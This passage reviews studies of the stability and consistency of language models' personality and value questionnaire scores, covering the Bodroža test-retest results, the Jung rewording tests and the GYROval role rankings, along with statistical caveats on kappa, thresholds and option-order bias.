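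### The same questions five days later

Bodroža and colleagues tested whether models' answers stay the same over time. They used personality scales and three questions on politics and religion, but no value questionnaire. They gave 21 scales to GPT-3 on 9 and 14 December 2022, and to six other models on 24 and 29 June 2024. According to the researchers, the companies did not update the models between the two sessions.

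They measured agreement between the sessions in two ways. Weighted kappa compares the disagreement between the two sets of ratings with the disagreement expected if the same ratings were paired at random:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

It is 1 for identical answers and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The intraclass correlation also has a maximum of 1 and accounts for how far apart the two ratings of an item are. Bodroža and colleagues called agreement fair if this correlation was at least 0.50 and its confidence interval excluded zero.

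By this standard, 17 of the 21 scales were stable in Llama 3, 16 in GPT-4o and 14 in GPT-3.5, but only six in GPT-4 and five in Gemini. Among the OpenAI models, stability fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then rose in GPT-4o. GPT-4 had negative kappas on seven scales, meaning its two sets of answers agreed less than they would by chance.

Some low kappa values are weak evidence of instability. On public self-consciousness, a seven-item scale, four models had a kappa of exactly 0. This happens when a model gives the same rating to every item in one session. Suppose a model answers 2 to all seven items on the first day, then answers 2 to six items and 3 to the last on the second day. Six of the seven answers are identical, but kappa is 0 because the observed disagreement, 1/7, equals the disagreement expected from random pairing. Two other models gave constant answers in both sessions, so the researchers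 could not calculate kappa for them. Their paper lists this scale among those with the least agreement, although the answers may hardly have changed.

Scale scores can also stay the same when the individual answers change. GPT-4o had a kappa of −0.80 on the six social anxiety items, which means many items rated high on one day were rated low on the other. If three high-rated items swap ratings with three low-rated ones, the average doesn't change, and a study that published only the average would report a perfect repetition.

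The experiment cannot separate change over the five days from ordinary variation between runs. Each model completed the scales only once per session, and two runs a minute apart would also have differed at the default settings. Separating the two would require several runs on each day. The experiment does measure how reliable a single run is, and single runs of GPT-4 and Gemini were not very reliable.

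### The same questions in another form

Jung and colleagues tested a sexism inventory, a racism scale and the MFQ on models that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. They asked each item separately and repeated everything with five random seeds. For each change of form, they measured the share of answers that stayed the same.

GPT-5 paraphrased the items, and two researchers corrected the results by hand. Because a paraphrase may also change people's answers, 150 Americans completed the original and reworded tests. Jung and colleagues then accepted a model as consistent if it was not an outlier among these people, with the lower limit at

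$$Q_1 - 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ mark the middle half of the human results. All 17 models passed on the MFQ, and only four ever fell below the limit on the racism scale.

This limit is lenient. If the middle half of people kept between 55% and 75% of their answers, the limit would be 55 − 30, or 25%, so a model that changed almost three quarters of its answers would count as consistent. Still, comparing models with people is a fairer test than requiring identical answers, and it does show that rewording changes models' answers no more than it changes some people's.

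The other two changes should have left every answer unchanged. When "Your answer:" was replaced with "Your answer?", most models kept at least 75% of their answers. The models ran at their default temperatures, so some answers would have changed even with an identical prompt, and this figure gives a rough idea of that variation. Listing the options in reverse order, with each number still attached to its label, changed far more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism inventory, about what random choice among six options would produce. Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism scale.

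Correlations between the tests looked more like those found in people. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (a rank correlation of 0.47), and those that scored higher on fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). With 17 models, a correlation must reach about 0.48 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so none of these correlations is reliable on its own. The questionnaire scores did not predict how the same models gave moral advice, recommended neighbourhoods or wrote reference letters.

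### Twenty models in four roles

Didenko and colleagues ask whether models keep their relative positions when the conditions change. Their test, GYROval, uses 224 newly written scenarios, each with two defensible actions, rather than items from the PVQ, MFQ or WVS. The scenarios cover two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, one from sacred to secular values and the other from obedience to emancipation. A model's score is the share of its answers on the secular or emancipative side.

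Each scenario asks the model to advise someone, act as an agent, choose on a person's behalf or judge another person's behaviour. Twenty models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered each scenario at least 30 times at temperature zero. The table shows how often some of them chose the second option. That option was the secular or emancipative action in 91.5% of the 141 scenarios whose options the researchers could classify automatically.

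| Model | Adviser | Agent | Choosing for someone | Judging someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores far above the other three in every role. DeepSeek V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b score about the same as advisers but far apart as agents. The average score across all twenty models rises from 0.57 when the model is the agent to 0.80 when it judges someone else, nearly a quarter of the scale.

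To measure how well the ranking holds, Didenko and colleagues used Kendall's $W$. Without tied ranks, it is

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

where $n$ models receive a rank under each of $m$ conditions, and $S$ adds up how far each model's total of ranks lies from the average total, squared. $W$ is 1 if the ranking never changes. Random rankings give $1/m$ on average, so 0.25 with four roles. Across the roles, $W$ was 0.74 on the emancipative dimension and 0.51 on the secular one, which corresponds to average rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.35. The top and bottom of the ranking were steady, but models in the middle moved a long way. T-Lite, a Russian model, went from 19th place to fourth on the emancipative dimension.

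Language and temperature mattered less. Eleven models also answered in Russian, and their rankings in the two languages correlated at 0.90 and 0.79 on the two dimensions. Five models answered with reasoning switched on and chose the same option in 90% to 97% of cases. In a 2025 study of Hofstede's cultural dimensions, members of the same team found that changing the language often shifted scores more than changing the model. They attribute the difference mainly to the earlier study's short attitude questions, which the newer study replaced with concrete scenarios. The theory, the items and the models also changed, so the cause remains open.

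A preference for the second option could also explain the stable rankings. Every model saw each scenario's two options in the same order, and the secular or emancipative action usually came second. A model that always picked the second option would score above 0.9 on the 141 classified scenarios, whatever the role, topic or language, and would rank near the top each time. A weaker preference for either position would also shift a model's scores in the same direction under every condition, making the ranking look more stable than the models' values are. A pilot test found no substantial effect of order, but the researchers did not record its size or which models it included. They plan a new run with both orders.

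GYROval also uses a single prompt template, so we can't tell from it whether another team's template would produce the same ranking. Its panel doesn't include successive versions of one model either. It does provide evidence that claims about models' relative positions can still hold after changes that shift every score, at least when the models differ widely. Comparable evidence is scarce. Didenko and colleagues reviewed fourteen earlier instruments for measuring values in language models and found that only three came with reliability statistics.

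### Which recent models have answered these questionnaires?

The most detailed profiles come from studies of the 57-item PVQ-RR, whose newest models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, date from 2024. The newer GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Medium 3.5 have answered 21 PVQ items as part of the European Social Survey, but Wightman and colleagues used the answers to measure similarity to people, not to rank the models' values.

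Studies of moral foundations cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 (Costa and colleagues) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jung and colleagues). Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol have judged the moral stories of Huang and colleagues, but the stories show how a model judges actions, not how it rates questionnaire statements. Zhang and colleagues cover far more models, but their scores come from WVS answers, so they can't extend a series of PVQ profiles. None of these studies reports results for the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in September 2026.

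Didenko and colleagues note that researchers have found the text of the PVQ in models' training data. Newer models may also have been trained on articles about earlier models' profiles, and could repeat a published order of values for that reason. Paraphrasing the items would reduce this risk but make comparisons with older profiles less exact.

Older profiles are a poor substitute for new ones, because scores can change considerably from one model to its successor, as they did between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini in the Lancaster experiments.
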